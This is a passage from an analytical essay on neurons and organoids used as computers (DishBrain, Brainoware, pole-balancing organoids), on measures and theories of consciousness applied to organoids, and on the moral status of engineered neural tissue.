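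van Till and Bunnik (2024), in *The End of Personification*, criticize the way people write about organoids and flat layers of neurons. Their subtitle refers to the mereological fallacy, the mistake of crediting a part with something that only the whole can do. It would be a mistake of this kind to say that someone's stomach is looking forward to lunch. Likewise, a person plays a game and wants to win, but a layer of cortical cells may only change its firing when the stimulation changes.

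In defence of Kagan and colleagues, scientists often give everyday words technical meanings, and the definition of "sentience" appears early in the article. But people who read only the title will take the word to mean feeling, and the experiment would have shown just as much if their title had said only that the neurons adapt. Even specialists can find the terms confusing. The subtitle of *Playing Brains*, an article on the ethics of DishBrain, contains the phrase "silicon sentience", although the silicon only runs the game and carries the signals.

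### When the software does the learning

In 2023, Cai and colleagues used a brain organoid in a different way, in a system called Brainoware. They relied on reservoir computing, which takes advantage of a complicated system's responses without having to train that system:

1. The computer sends a signal, such as a recording of speech, into the "reservoir", here an organoid.
2. It measures the response at many points, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on.
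3. Ordinary software calculates a weighted sum, *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, and uses it as the answer.
4. Training adjusts the weights *w* until the answers are right as often as possible.

Suppose one speaker's voice produces 5, 1 and 3 spikes at three electrodes, and another's produces 2, 4 and 3. With weights of 1, −1 and 0, the output is 4 for the first speaker and −2 for the second, so the software can tell them apart by the sign. The organoid helped by responding differently to the two voices, but it would have done so before any training. Only the software learned which response belonged to which speaker.

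According to Robbins and colleagues, Cai's organoids classified snippets of speech and predicted the behaviour of mathematical equations, with machine learning in the output layer. They describe the approach as unsupervised, meaning that the tissue received no signal indicating which answers were right. The tissue may still have changed as signals passed through it. Researchers could measure how much this contributed by stopping the connections from changing and seeing how much worse the answers get. But in reservoir computing, the learning that fits the answers to the task happens in the conventional output layer.

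A reservoir needs responses that are varied enough and that fade gradually. Ripples in a tank of water have both properties, so a reservoir doesn't need to be alive either. Showing that tissue is better would therefore require comparing it with other reservoirs that use the same output layer. *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (2025) treats organoids as computing elements for reading Braille, and the same comparison would be needed there.

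### Balancing a pole

Robbins and colleagues gave organoids the harder problem of balancing a pole on a cart in a simulation. The pole is hinged at the bottom, and the cart has to keep moving left or right to stop it from falling, much as people move a hand to balance a ruler. The organoids were made of mouse cortical tissue and were smaller than a peppercorn.

Before training, the team recorded each organoid's activity and stimulated up to 32 neurons, one at a time, to find out which others responded. They then chose two neurons to receive information and two to control the cart, preferring pairs with strong direct connections. They also chose a separate group of neurons for the training signals.

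The two input neurons received pulses at frequencies that depended on the pole's angle θ from the vertical:

*f*₁ = [7(0.15 − sin θ)]² and *f*₂ = [7(0.15 + sin θ)]²

(In the December 2024 preprint, the 7 is outside the square, but the frequencies given there fit the version used here.) When the pole was upright, each neuron received about 1.1 pulses per second. At 16°, where the attempt ended, one received about 0.8 and the other about 8.9. The computer then pushed the cart left or right with up to 10 newtons of force, based on the difference between the firing rates of the two output neurons.

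The team gave no training signal while the pole was up. After an attempt, the computer compared the average time of the last five attempts with that of the last 20. If the recent average was lower, it stimulated some of the training neurons for 0.3 seconds. In the "adaptive" condition, an algorithm chose which ones by keeping a value *V* for each:

new *V* = *V* + 0.3 × (*R* − *V*) × *E*

*R* is how long the pole stayed up, in seconds, and *E* is larger if the computer stimulated that neuron recently. For example, if a neuron has a value of 20 and an *E* of 1, and the next attempt lasts 40 seconds, its value rises to 26. The computer chose neurons with higher values more often.

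The algorithm learned which stimulation tended to help, and the organoid learned as the stimulation changed it. But the algorithm didn't steer the cart, so the organoid had to keep the pole up by itself.

The team ran training in cycles of about 15 minutes and counted a cycle as proficient if the best tenth of attempts lasted longer than 20.5 seconds. The best simulated random controller reached this threshold only 1% of the time. Across 16 organoids, the preprint reports:

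| Training signal | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random neurons | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) gives slightly different figures from the published article and compares 46% for adaptive training with 4.5% for random training. The 46% comes from experiments that used only adaptive training, so this comparison exaggerates the effect. The fairest comparison comes from the experiments that alternated between conditions, in which adaptive training raised the rate from 4.4% to 22.8%, still a large and significant improvement. Adaptive training also stimulated two neurons at a time, while random training stimulated five, so the choice of neurons may not explain the whole gap.

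An organoid could count as proficient without being an expert, since up to nine in ten attempts in a proficient cycle could fall short of the threshold. One organoid's balancing time rose from about 10 seconds to more than 60. By comparison, a few lines of code can keep a simulated pole upright indefinitely by pushing the cart according to the pole's angle and speed.

The learning didn't last either, and the organoids were back at their original level after 45 minutes of rest. David Haussler, one of the project's leaders, thinks longer-lasting learning will probably require more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several brain regions. DishBrain's cultures similarly seemed to relearn the game in each session.

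Still, the experiment is good evidence that cortical tissue can adapt without a body or the brain's usual reward system. Keith Hengen, a biologist who wasn't involved, concludes that "the capacity for adaptive computation is intrinsic to cortical tissue itself". The evidence supports this for short-term adaptation guided by an algorithm. It doesn't show that the organoids understood the task, and ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* says they didn't.

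### Neurons against learning algorithms

The closest thing to a test of Kak's practical claim is *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), which compares DishBrain's cultures with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms. These algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, train artificial neural networks by trial and reward. Each trained 150 separate networks on Pong.

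Each network played 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes. In the later part of the session, the cultures made more hits per rally than all three algorithms, whether the algorithms received images or the positions of the ball and paddle. The cultures also averaged fewer missed serves and more long rallies, but many of these differences were not statistically significant.

Khajehnejad and colleagues conclude that the cultures are more sample-efficient. Here a sample is a rally, so the claim is that the cultures play better after the same small number of rallies. This doesn't mean that they play better in the end or need less equipment. A simulated game doesn't have to run in real time, so a computer could play far more than 70 rallies in 20 minutes, but neurons can't be sped up.

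Sample efficiency can matter a lot outside simulations. A household robot that had to drop a thousand plates before learning to carry one would be useless, however fast its processor. So it was reasonable to limit the number of rallies, but other parts of the match favoured the neurons:

- The algorithms received the difference between two successive images, so a paddle that hadn't moved disappeared from view. Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that this noticeably reduced performance.
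- When the algorithms received positions instead of images, they again got only the change since the previous frame. That would show how far the ball and paddle had moved, but not whether the ball was above or below the paddle.
- In a third version, the input was meant to resemble DishBrain's. But the algorithms received the ball's height in the court, while the cultures received its height relative to the paddle, which is what a player needs to know.
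- The networks that received positions had no hidden layers, the intermediate stages that let a network combine its inputs in complicated ways.

The neurons also had a head start, because evolution shaped how they connect and change, while the artificial networks started from random settings. Someone choosing a material for a machine could fairly count this as an advantage of biology, but then the artificial networks should get a head start too, such as prior training on similar games.

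The comparison therefore shows that the cultures beat three restricted algorithms over a short match. It doesn't show that living neurons generally learn from fewer examples than computers do. A fairer match would give both sides the same information, include algorithms designed to learn from little data, and continue long enough to show whether and when the computer overtakes the culture. Having an independent laboratory run the match would also help, because Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, took part in this comparison.

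### Neurons as a product

Cortical Labs has since turned this approach into a commercial computer, the CL1, which houses living human neurons and connects them to software. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) cites a paper by Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, on a programming interface for such closed loops. *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) describes the Neuroplatform, through which the company FinalSpark gives universities remote access to human brain organoids. The overview calls organoids' capabilities "still speculative".

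Such services could let more groups check the research by repeating experiments without growing their own tissue. But neurons being available to buy or rent isn't evidence that they compute well. Geekweek's *Narodziny żywych procesorów. Ludzkie neurony sterują dziś robotami*, a Polish news article from November 2026, reports that living neurons are learning to navigate, read Braille and control robots. To judge claims like these, a buyer would need to know how well the same set-up works without the neurons, how much of the work the software does, and whether the tissue can still do the task the next day.

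Research on simpler changes in organoids helps explain why training is difficult. *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks necessary* (2025) found that connections in human organoids can change for short or long periods, depending on the input. Learning requires such changes to happen in the right connections. *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) examines how responses weaken under repeated stimulation. An organoid that responds less after a hundred pulses has changed through experience, but it hasn't necessarily learned a task.

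### The energy argument

Supporters of biological computing often point out how little energy neurons use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has about 86 billion neurons. If every neuron used the same share, the 800,000 cells of a DishBrain culture would need:

20 W × 800,000 / 86,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0002 W

That is about 0.2 milliwatts, far less than any ordinary computer uses. The estimate is rough because not all the cells in a culture are neurons and cells in a dish may use more or less energy than cells in a brain.

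The neurons need a lot of equipment to work, though. DishBrain's cultures lived in an incubator that kept them at 36 °C and controlled humidity, oxygen and carbon dioxide. Researchers replaced half of the nutrient fluid every two days. During the game, the electronics read 1,024 electrodes 20,000 times a second, and a computer detected the spikes, ran the game and worked out the next pulses. If this equipment drew 100 watts, a figure assumed for illustration, it would use more than 500,000 times as much power as the neurons.

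The algorithms in Khajehnejad and colleagues' comparison ran on an ordinary quad-core processor. DishBrain needed a computer as well as living neurons and an incubator, so playing Pong this way almost certainly took more energy than doing it in software alone.

This could change with larger tissues or with many cultures in one incubator, because the energy used by the equipment would be spread over more neurons. The energy argument is therefore reasonable for research into organoids that do much more computing than these cultures. For present devices, a fair figure would be the energy the whole system uses per completed task, including the energy needed to grow the cells and replace them when they die.

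### Flexibility without creativity

DishBrain's neurons had never received signals about a ball, yet many of the cultures developed responses that improved their play. Robbins and colleagues observed that organoids with very different wiring came to balance the pole in similar ways. This flexibility is limited, because people chose the game, the codes and the feedback, and the tissue had to adapt its activity within that arrangement. By contrast, a cook in a stranger's kitchen has to work out what is relevant without first having the kitchen encoded as eight signals.

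Kak's claim would get more support from a culture that could cope with a change its trainers hadn't prepared it for. For instance, the trainers could swap the two motor regions mid-game, so that the activity that used to move the paddle up now moved it down. They could also teach the culture a second game and see whether it learned faster than an untrained culture. Neither the DishBrain nor the pole experiments tested this. Astra, by contrast, had to work out the rules of many unfamiliar games, and did so with more success than any of these tissues has had with one.

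Artificial networks can lose the ability to learn after long training, and living neurons might retain it better. DishBrain's cultures still improved within sessions on each of three days, but three days is too short to test this. The more basic problem for now is that the tissues forget a simple skill before anyone can build on it.

None of these devices has shown creativity. The experiments measured only how well the tissue returned a ball or balanced a pole, which engineers already know how to do. Answering random pulses with new patterns of spikes isn't enough, since a random number generator also produces new patterns. A test of creativity would have to let the tissue produce a solution that its trainers hadn't thought of but could recognize as valuable.

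## Checking engineered tissue for consciousness

People usually find out whether someone is conscious by asking or by watching what they do. A dish of neurons can't answer questions and has no face or limbs to watch. Engineers can give it behaviour by connecting it to a game, as they did with DishBrain, but they choose what the behaviour will be. Moving a paddle in the game therefore isn't a sign of experience in the way a wince is.

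Doctors have a similar problem with some patients who have emerged from a coma. People with locked-in syndrome are aware but may be able to move only their eyes, and a bedside examination can miss their awareness. So neuroscientists have looked for a sign of consciousness that doesn't require speech or movement. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is one of the best-tested measures, so it is an obvious candidate for tissue that can't report anything.

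### The perturbational complexity index

The index starts from two features of experience. Every experience is a single whole, since nobody sees the left half of a face separately from the right half. It is also one of a vast number of experiences that the person could have had instead. If brain activity shares these features, a conscious brain should respond to a prod in a way that spreads widely but differs from place to place. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, measures this in four steps:

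1. A magnetic coil next to the head delivers a brief pulse to one spot on the cortex. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the next 300 milliseconds. The team repeats the pulse some 150 to 250 times and averages the recordings.
2. A computer estimates where in the cortex the signals came from. It fills in a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, with a 1 where the pulse caused significant activity and a 0 everywhere else.
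3. A compression algorithm counts how many distinct pieces it needs to describe the table. GIF image files use the same kind of compression, as Scientific American's *A New Method to Measure Consciousness Discovered* points out.
4. The computer divides this count by roughly what a random table of the same size, with the same share of 1s, would give.

The standard formula is:

PCI = *c* × log₂(*L*) / (*L* × *H*)

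Here *c* is the number of pieces, and *L* is the number of entries in the table. *H* is the source entropy, −*p* log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of 1s. *H* equals 1 when half the entries are 1s and falls towards 0 as either digit becomes rare.

The index is low if the pulse affects only the area around it. It is also low if activity across the whole cortex rises and falls together, because the rows then repeat one another and compress well. It is high only if many areas respond, each in its own way.

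A short string shows how the counting works. Read it from left to right, and end a piece as soon as it is a sequence that hasn't appeared before. (The earlier appearance may overlap with the piece.) Take two strings of 16 digits, each with eight 1s:

- 0101010101010101 splits into 0 / 1 / 01010101010101. After the first two digits, every digit repeats the one two places earlier, so the rest is a single piece and *c* is 3.
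- 0110001101000111 splits into 0 / 1 / 10 / 001 / 101 / 000111, so *c* is 6.

Since log₂(16) is 4 and *H* is 1, the formula gives 3 × 4 / 16 = 0.75 for the first string and 6 × 4 / 16 = 1.5 for the second. Neither value can be compared with a brain's, because the formula works properly only for long strings. If the alternation went on for a million digits, *c* would still be 3 and the result would be about 0.00006, while a random string of that length would score close to 1.

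### Where the threshold comes from

In Casali's study, 32 healthy people scored between 0.44 and 0.67 while awake. During deep sleep or under one of three anaesthetics, the scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.31. The threshold of 0.31 is therefore the highest score the team found in people who had clearly lost consciousness.

The patients' scores fitted this scale. Six patients in a vegetative state scored between 0.19 and 0.31, those in a minimally conscious state, who show intermittent signs of awareness, scored between 0.32 and 0.49, and two with locked-in syndrome scored between 0.51 and 0.62. One healthy sleeper scored 0.46 and reported a dream on waking, so the index seems to track experience and not just responsiveness.

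Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, then validated the index on a larger group. They first tested it on 150 healthy people and brain-injured patients who could all confirm whether they had been conscious, and only then applied it to patients who couldn't.

Another laboratory's results show a limit of this kind of validation. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) found that 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cutoff, but so did 4 of 11 patients who had seemed entirely unaware. Without a report from those four patients, it is hard to tell whether the index or the bedside examination was wrong, even though the index was designed for human brains.

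### Moving the index to a dish

*Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* reports a suggestion by Andrea Lavazza and Marcello Massimini, one of the index's developers, that it might also work on organoids. Researchers already have most of the techniques needed. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* describes a version for rats that uses electrodes inside the skull. As in people, the value fell sharply when the animals were anaesthetised. *Electrical stimulation elicits space- and parameter-dependent spiking responses in human cortical organoids* (2025) reports how organoids respond to different kinds of electrical pulses.

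An organoid version would need several changes:

- An electrode or a flash of light would have to replace the magnetic coil, which stimulates far too large an area for something the size of a peppercorn.
- Electrodes touching the tissue would replace those on the scalp. Nobody would then have to estimate where the signals came from, but a flat array records mainly the cells closest to it.
- The software would have to remove the trace of the pulse itself, which it could otherwise mistake for a response.
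- The researchers would have to choose a new time window. In people, the values for conscious and unconscious states start to separate about 100 milliseconds after the pulse, once signals have travelled between distant areas. An organoid has no distant areas.

The resulting number would not mean the same as a human score, because each row in the human table stands for a patch of cortex with a huge number of neurons, while a row in the organoid's table might stand for a few cells. The choice of electrodes would also affect the score. If the researchers moved them so close together that neighbouring electrodes recorded the same cells, many rows would repeat and the index would fall, although the tissue hadn't changed.

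A more basic problem is that the threshold separates conscious from unconscious states in the same kind of brain. Everyone in Casali's healthy group had a brain capable of consciousness, and the index showed whether they were conscious at the time. An organoid may lack that capacity altogether, so it could score above the threshold without being conscious.

A good theory of why the index works could help bridge this gap. The Scientific American article questions whether the link to theory is as close as Casali claims. This matters little in a hospital, where researchers can test the index on patients who later wake up and talk, but it matters a lot for organoids, because without such reports the theory is the only reason to expect the index to work.

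Adding an anaesthetic to the dish wouldn't solve this. A fall in the index would show that the drug makes the tissue's responses simpler, which it might do even if the tissue had never been conscious.

Researchers could avoid stimulation by measuring how hard the tissue's spontaneous activity is to compress. Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, did this with people's scalp recordings and found that complexity fell under the anaesthetic. But random noise is also hard to compress, so a dish of unconnected neurons firing at random could score highly. Using a pulse avoids this problem because only activity that reliably follows the pulse counts.

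*Playing Brains* distinguishes between being able to have experiences and having a particular one. The index concerns only the first, so even a trustworthy high score couldn't show whether a tissue was in pain or experiencing something like the hum of a refrigerator.

### Brain waves like a premature baby's

In 2019, Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues reported that human cortical organoids produce something like brain waves. After a few months in culture, the organoids showed rhythmic activity that grew stronger and more complex with age, as Olena described in The Scientist. The team also found similarities between this activity and recordings from premature babies. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* compares the activity at six months with that of a fetus in mid to late development.

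This was a striking result about how neural networks develop, but it is much weaker evidence of experience, partly because nobody knows what premature babies experience. Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* reports that people were unsure what to make of the comparison. If a baby's brain activity at that age isn't yet enough for consciousness, an organoid that matched it perfectly wouldn't be conscious either.

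The match is also only partial. Comparisons like this one rely on features of the signal, such as how often bursts occur and how long the pauses between them last, and systems that work differently can share those features. The baby's bursts come from a whole brain inside a body, while the organoid's come from a small piece of cortex-like tissue that connects to nothing.

Later work suggests another explanation for the similarity. UC Santa Cruz (2025) reports that organoids develop structured firing patterns within months, long before a human brain could process complex sights or sounds. These patterns resemble the brain's default activity, which outlines the range of responses the senses can later produce. The tissue may therefore be forming circuits for experiences it never has.

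### What the main theories imply

*Integrated information theory* comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who also worked on the PCI. It identifies consciousness with integrated information, written Φ (phi). In a simplified version, one calculates Φ like this:

1. Work out how much the system's present state reveals about its past and future states.
2. Imagine cutting the system into two parts that can't affect each other, and work out how much of this information disappears.
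3. Do the same for every possible cut. Φ is the loss from the cut that does the least damage.

A camera's sensor can register an enormous number of images, but its light detectors don't affect one another. Cutting the sensor in two loses nothing, so its Φ is zero. Two switches that copy each other have a Φ above zero, because any cut destroys their connection. The theory implies that even these switches are slightly conscious, which its critics find absurd.

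Neurons in an organoid connect in loops, so the theory allows some consciousness there too. The amount is impossible to calculate because there are too many ways to cut the network into two groups. Ten neurons can be cut in 511 ways and 300 neurons in about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An organoid can have a million cells. The PCI can serve as a rough substitute because it also combines integration with variety, but it doesn't measure Φ.

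Organoids are much less likely to be conscious on *global workspace theory*. A driver thinking about dinner can follow a bend in the road without noticing it. If a child runs into the road, the sight of the child suddenly becomes available to the systems for memory, speech, planning and movement. On this theory, that broadcast makes the sight conscious. In the version Stanislas Dehaene helped develop, neurons with long-range connections carry the broadcast, which starts with an abrupt surge of activity called ignition.

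An ordinary organoid has no specialized systems for a broadcast to reach. It can produce bursts in which most of its neurons fire together. These may resemble ignition, but a burst that is the same every time carries no particular content. Similar widespread, synchronized activity occurs in people during generalized seizures, when they lose consciousness.

The theory also doesn't favour living tissue. Gurnee and colleagues have reported a structure inside a large language model that resembles a workspace, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026) find several close parallels to the human one, along with limits. On this theory, a computer program may therefore have more of the relevant organization than an organoid. Integrated information theory probably reverses the order, because its measure depends on the physical connections in a computer chip rather than on the program.

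Theories that require a body for consciousness usually rule out consciousness in organoids, and Seth's account makes it doubtful for the same reason. According to *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, the temporo-spatial theory rules it out in current organoids because they can't relate to an environment.

*Theories that require a brainstem* are based on the fact that a small injury there can put a person in a coma. The brainstem might only switch the cortex on, as a power supply does for a computer, in which case researchers might be able to replace it with the right chemicals. But if feelings arise in the brainstem itself, a cortical organoid lacks the tissue that produces them, while other organoids may have it. Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* describes how Annie Kathuria's laboratory at Johns Hopkins joined a brainstem organoid to others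 in 2025, making a rudimentary model of a fetal brain about the size of a small blueberry.

A last group of theories holds that consciousness can arise locally, in small parts of the brain. The neurobiologist Semir Zeki, for example, thinks that small networks can each support a "microconsciousness", such as consciousness of a colour, without involving the whole brain. On this view, an organoid's small size doesn't rule out consciousness.

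The table applies each theory to three tissues. The entries are inferences from the theories, not measurements.

| Theory | Cortical organoid | Joined regions, including a brainstem | Neurons playing a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Some consciousness, amount unknown | More, if the regions strongly affect one another | Depends on the neurons' connections, not on the game |
| Global workspace | No | Not without wide sharing of information between regions | No |
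| Body required | No | Probably not | Doubtful, since the paddle isn't a body that the cells have to keep alive |
| Feelings arise in the brainstem | No | Possibly | No |
| Microconsciousness | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Researchers can't yet settle the matter by picking the theory with the best record. In 2025, a large collaboration published experiments that tested integrated information theory against global workspace theory in human volunteers. The results challenged core assumptions of both theories, according to the Bernstein Network, an association of computational neuroscientists.

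### Whether isolated tissue could be aware

Many specialists think that current organoids lack too many of the brain's features to be conscious. Hank Greely, a law professor who works with organoid researchers, told Undark that they "don't have the right architecture". Kosik (2024) points out that organoids are tiny, whereas the brain works on the scale of whole cortical areas. They usually also lack blood vessels and microglia, the brain's immune cells. Kosik also doubts that anyone can match a small piece of tissue to a stage of brain development, which further weakens the comparison with premature babies. Faravelli and colleagues' five-year-old organoids are a partial exception, at least in their chemical marks.

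There is also a strong philosophical argument against consciousness in the usual isolated organoid. Experiences are usually about something, such as a sunset or a sore foot. Activity in a person's visual cortex can represent a sunset because light from sunsets has caused similar activity, and because the person can respond, for example by pointing. Spikes in an organoid that has never received a signal from outside or affected anything don't seem to represent anything. The argument is weaker for organoids with light-sensitive cells, and for neurons in a closed loop.

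Some arguments against organoid consciousness are weaker. The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* reports that a panel on organoid ethics agreed unanimously that organoids aren't conscious, using a definition of consciousness that involves creating and retaining memories. But people with severe amnesia can't form lasting memories and still feel a burn. Organoids that have learned to balance a pole also retain something for a few minutes, which hardly shows that they are conscious.

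The best arguments on the other side come from cases in which human brains have lost contact with the world. A dreamer sees and hears things although little gets in through the senses and the body barely moves. Casali mentions ketamine anaesthesia as a similar state. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes cut all the connections between one hemisphere and the rest of the brain but leave the hemisphere in place with its blood supply. Nobody knows whether such a hemisphere has experiences, but if it does, it is an island of awareness, unable to receive or send any sign.

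These cases show that consciousness may not need current input or output, but not that it can begin without them. Dreams draw on what the brain has learned from years of contact with the world, and an organoid has nothing comparable to draw on. Evidence about organoids would have to come from neural tissue that had been isolated from the start, and such tissue couldn't give a report for anyone to check.

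Isolated cortical organoids are therefore poor candidates for consciousness, but mostly because they lack features that engineers are already adding, for instance by joining brain regions into assembloids. Wood, Wang and colleagues, in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, treat consciousness in organoids as a possibility researchers should confront.

### Eight proposed tests

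On 11 November 2026, Dehaene and Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist at Ruhr University Bochum, published a proposal in *Neuron* for testing organoids for consciousness. The Bernstein Network's *How to test whether brain organoids possess conciousness* (2026) is based on this research. In Weiler's *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* (2026), Melloni says that she doesn't think organoids are conscious now, but that they might be in future because the technology is developing so quickly.

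*Научат думать?*, a Russian news report from 5-tv.ru, describes the proposal as eight tests of increasing difficulty and explains the idea with sounds. Someone who repeatedly hears "ba-ba-ba-ba-bu" comes to expect the "bu". If the sequence changes to "ba-ba-ba-ba-ba", the listener notices that something is wrong, even though the last sound is one of the most familiar. Detecting a different sound doesn't require conscious attention, but noticing that a whole pattern has changed may.

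With an organoid, electrical pulses would replace the sounds. For example, a researcher could repeatedly deliver four pulses at electrode A and one at electrode B, and then deliver five at A. Neurons often respond less to a repeated stimulus, so a strong response to the pulse at B would prove little. If the fifth pulse at A caused an unusually strong response, this effect couldn't explain it, and the tissue would seem to have learned the sequence.

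Leaving out an expected pulse is an especially important test, because nothing stimulates the tissue at that moment and any response has to come from the tissue itself. Such a response could still have a simple explanation, since a network that had fallen into rhythm with the pulses might fire once more on schedule, like a swing that keeps going after the last push. Varying the timing of the pulses would help to distinguish this rhythm from an expectation about the sequence.

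Nobody appears to have tried the eight tests on an organoid yet. Similar tests on patients have a mixed record. Casali notes that some brain responses to an unexpected sound can be missing in conscious people and present in unconscious ones. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* found that the complexity of the response to a changed sound pattern predicted a patient's state much better than the size of the usual brain responses. An organoid experiment could measure both complexity and size, since it would involve stimulating the tissue and recording from it anyway.

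A few lines of code can also detect that a sequence has changed, so the tests are more informative about tissue that already resembles a brain in other ways than about learning systems in general. Melloni and Dehaene treat success on several tests as a reason to investigate further, which seems about right.

### How a test can go wrong

A test can give a false positive by detecting something that accompanies consciousness in people but occurs without it in a dish. Neuroscience News reports on a study arguing that standard experiments can lead to this mistake. In one such experiment, a second image follows the first so quickly that people don't see the first. But the second image also interferes with the brain's processing of the first, so a signal that disappears may reflect that processing rather than the experience of seeing the image.

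False positives matter most if conscious organoids are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one organoid in 1,000 is conscious, and that a test detects 95% of the conscious ones but also gives a positive result for 5% of the others. The probability that an organoid with a positive result is conscious would then be:

0.001 × 0.95 / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

That is about 2%. For organoids, nobody knows any of the three numbers.

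A false negative can occur because the electrodes miss the active cells, the pulse is too weak to produce a response, or the tissue is in a sleep-like state during the test. The test may also measure the wrong thing. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* points out that nearly all the leading theories of consciousness rest on data from neurotypical adults who can describe their experiences. An organoid could in principle feel something through circuits that no adult brain has.

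The third mistake is to assume the theory that the experiment was meant to test. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project that will try to produce sleep-like and wake-like states in organoids and then see whether activity spreads abruptly, as global workspace theory predicts for consciousness, or more gradually, as integrated information theory does. This could reveal a good deal about how brain tissue changes state. But if the activity spread abruptly, a supporter of integrated information theory could reply that the organoid wasn't conscious in the way the other theory requires. Organoids can't settle such a dispute by reporting what they saw, as human volunteers can.

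A test would be more credible if researchers fixed the passing score in advance and ran the same test on heart muscle, a simple program, and the kind of hydrogel that improved at Pong. If any of these passed, most people would think the test was measuring something other than consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues required the mathematical model they built for AI to give the right results for a human being and a thermostat before they applied it to harder cases.

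Using tests from rival theories would also help. A high complexity score and a high estimate of Φ would count almost as one piece of evidence, because both rest on the same ideas. An organoid that also detected broken sequences, shared information between its regions and regulated something like a body would be a far stronger candidate, because the case for its consciousness would no longer depend on a single theory being true.

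## Deciding whether such tissue may be made

Even if Kak is right that only living tissue can be creative and flexible enough, it doesn't follow that people should make such tissue, or even that they may. Only a human heart can save some patients, but a surgeon may not take one from a passer-by.

### From "can" to "should"

Kak's advice needs at least five premises besides the claim about biology:

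1. People need machines that are more creative and flexible than the ones they have.
2. Engineered tissue can meet this need, not just an evolved brain in a body.
3. Nothing less objectionable can meet it.
4. The benefits outweigh the harms, including any harm to the tissue itself.
5. Making and using the tissue wouldn't violate anyone's rights.

Since Kak wants structures that are or could become conscious, he also needs to explain why unconscious tissue wouldn't be enough, or why it would be good to have more conscious beings.

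The third premise is harder to defend than it looks, because people are already creative and flexible biological machines, and there are billions of them. Someone who wants a helper that can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen can hire a cook, who will expect wages and time off and may resign. An engineered brain would be more convenient largely because it would not demand wages, time off or the freedom to leave, so its appeal depends partly on its having no right to them.

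Greely (2018) describes a similar attraction in medicine. Much of the most informative research on living human brains would violate people's rights, so scientists look for substitutes without "such an inconvenient moral status". But the more closely a substitute resembles a human brain, the harder it is to be sure it lacks that status.

If Kak is right that people will soon engineer conscious structures, that is a reason to agree on rules in advance, but not a reason to build the structures.

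### What gives a being moral status

A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, unlike scratching a car, which wrongs the owner. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status.

The most widely accepted basis for moral standing is *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) assumes that all sentient beings, and only they, have moral standing. On this view, an organoid that could feel pain would have the same standing whether its cells came from mice or humans.

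An organoid might not need a body to suffer. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) points to phantom pain, in which the brain's pain mechanisms become active without a physical stimulus. Similar mechanisms in an organoid might become active unpredictably. In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, the ethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu (2020) write that a conscious organoid might also suffer from having no sensory input.

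*Consciousness without good or bad feeling* is a harder case, since an organoid might experience a patch of colour without finding it pleasant or unpleasant. Koplin and Savulescu treat the start of consciousness as the moral threshold because suffering first becomes possible there. That is a reason to be careful with any conscious tissue, but it doesn't show that neutral experience matters in itself. Anyone who thinks it does would have to explain how people could treat the tissue well or badly if nothing felt good or bad to it.

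*Complex cognition* includes rationality, moral agency and developed self-awareness. Many philosophers think a being needs abilities like these to be a person and have the especially strong rights of persons. Koplin and Savulescu doubt that organoids will develop these abilities without meaningful contact with the outside world. If complex cognition gave a system moral status even without consciousness, Astra would have a better claim to moral status than any organoid.

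Human origin can't be enough by itself to give tissue moral status, because a kidney organoid or a hair clipping consists of human cells too. Koplin and Savulescu note that a human organoid would presumably lack a fetus's potential to become a person and wouldn't belong to the human community. The cells' origin does matter to the donor, who may have views about their use.

The table applies these four grounds to an isolated neural organoid and to a biobot without neurons. The entries are inferences.

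| Ground | Neural organoid | Biobot |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Doubtful now, more plausible with a working brainstem | Very unlikely |
| Consciousness without good or bad feeling | Possible on some theories | Very unlikely |
| Complex cognition | No, though long contact with an environment might change this | No |
| Human origin | Yes, if the cells are human | Yes for anthrobots, no for xenobots |

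Birch excludes single-celled organisms and organoids without neural tissue from serious concern about sentience, and his reasons seem to apply to most biobots too. Biobots are alive and can act in surprising ways, which their defenders could cite in reply. But being alive can't be enough for moral status, because then it would be gravely wrong to kill bacteria with antibiotics.

### Metzinger's moratorium

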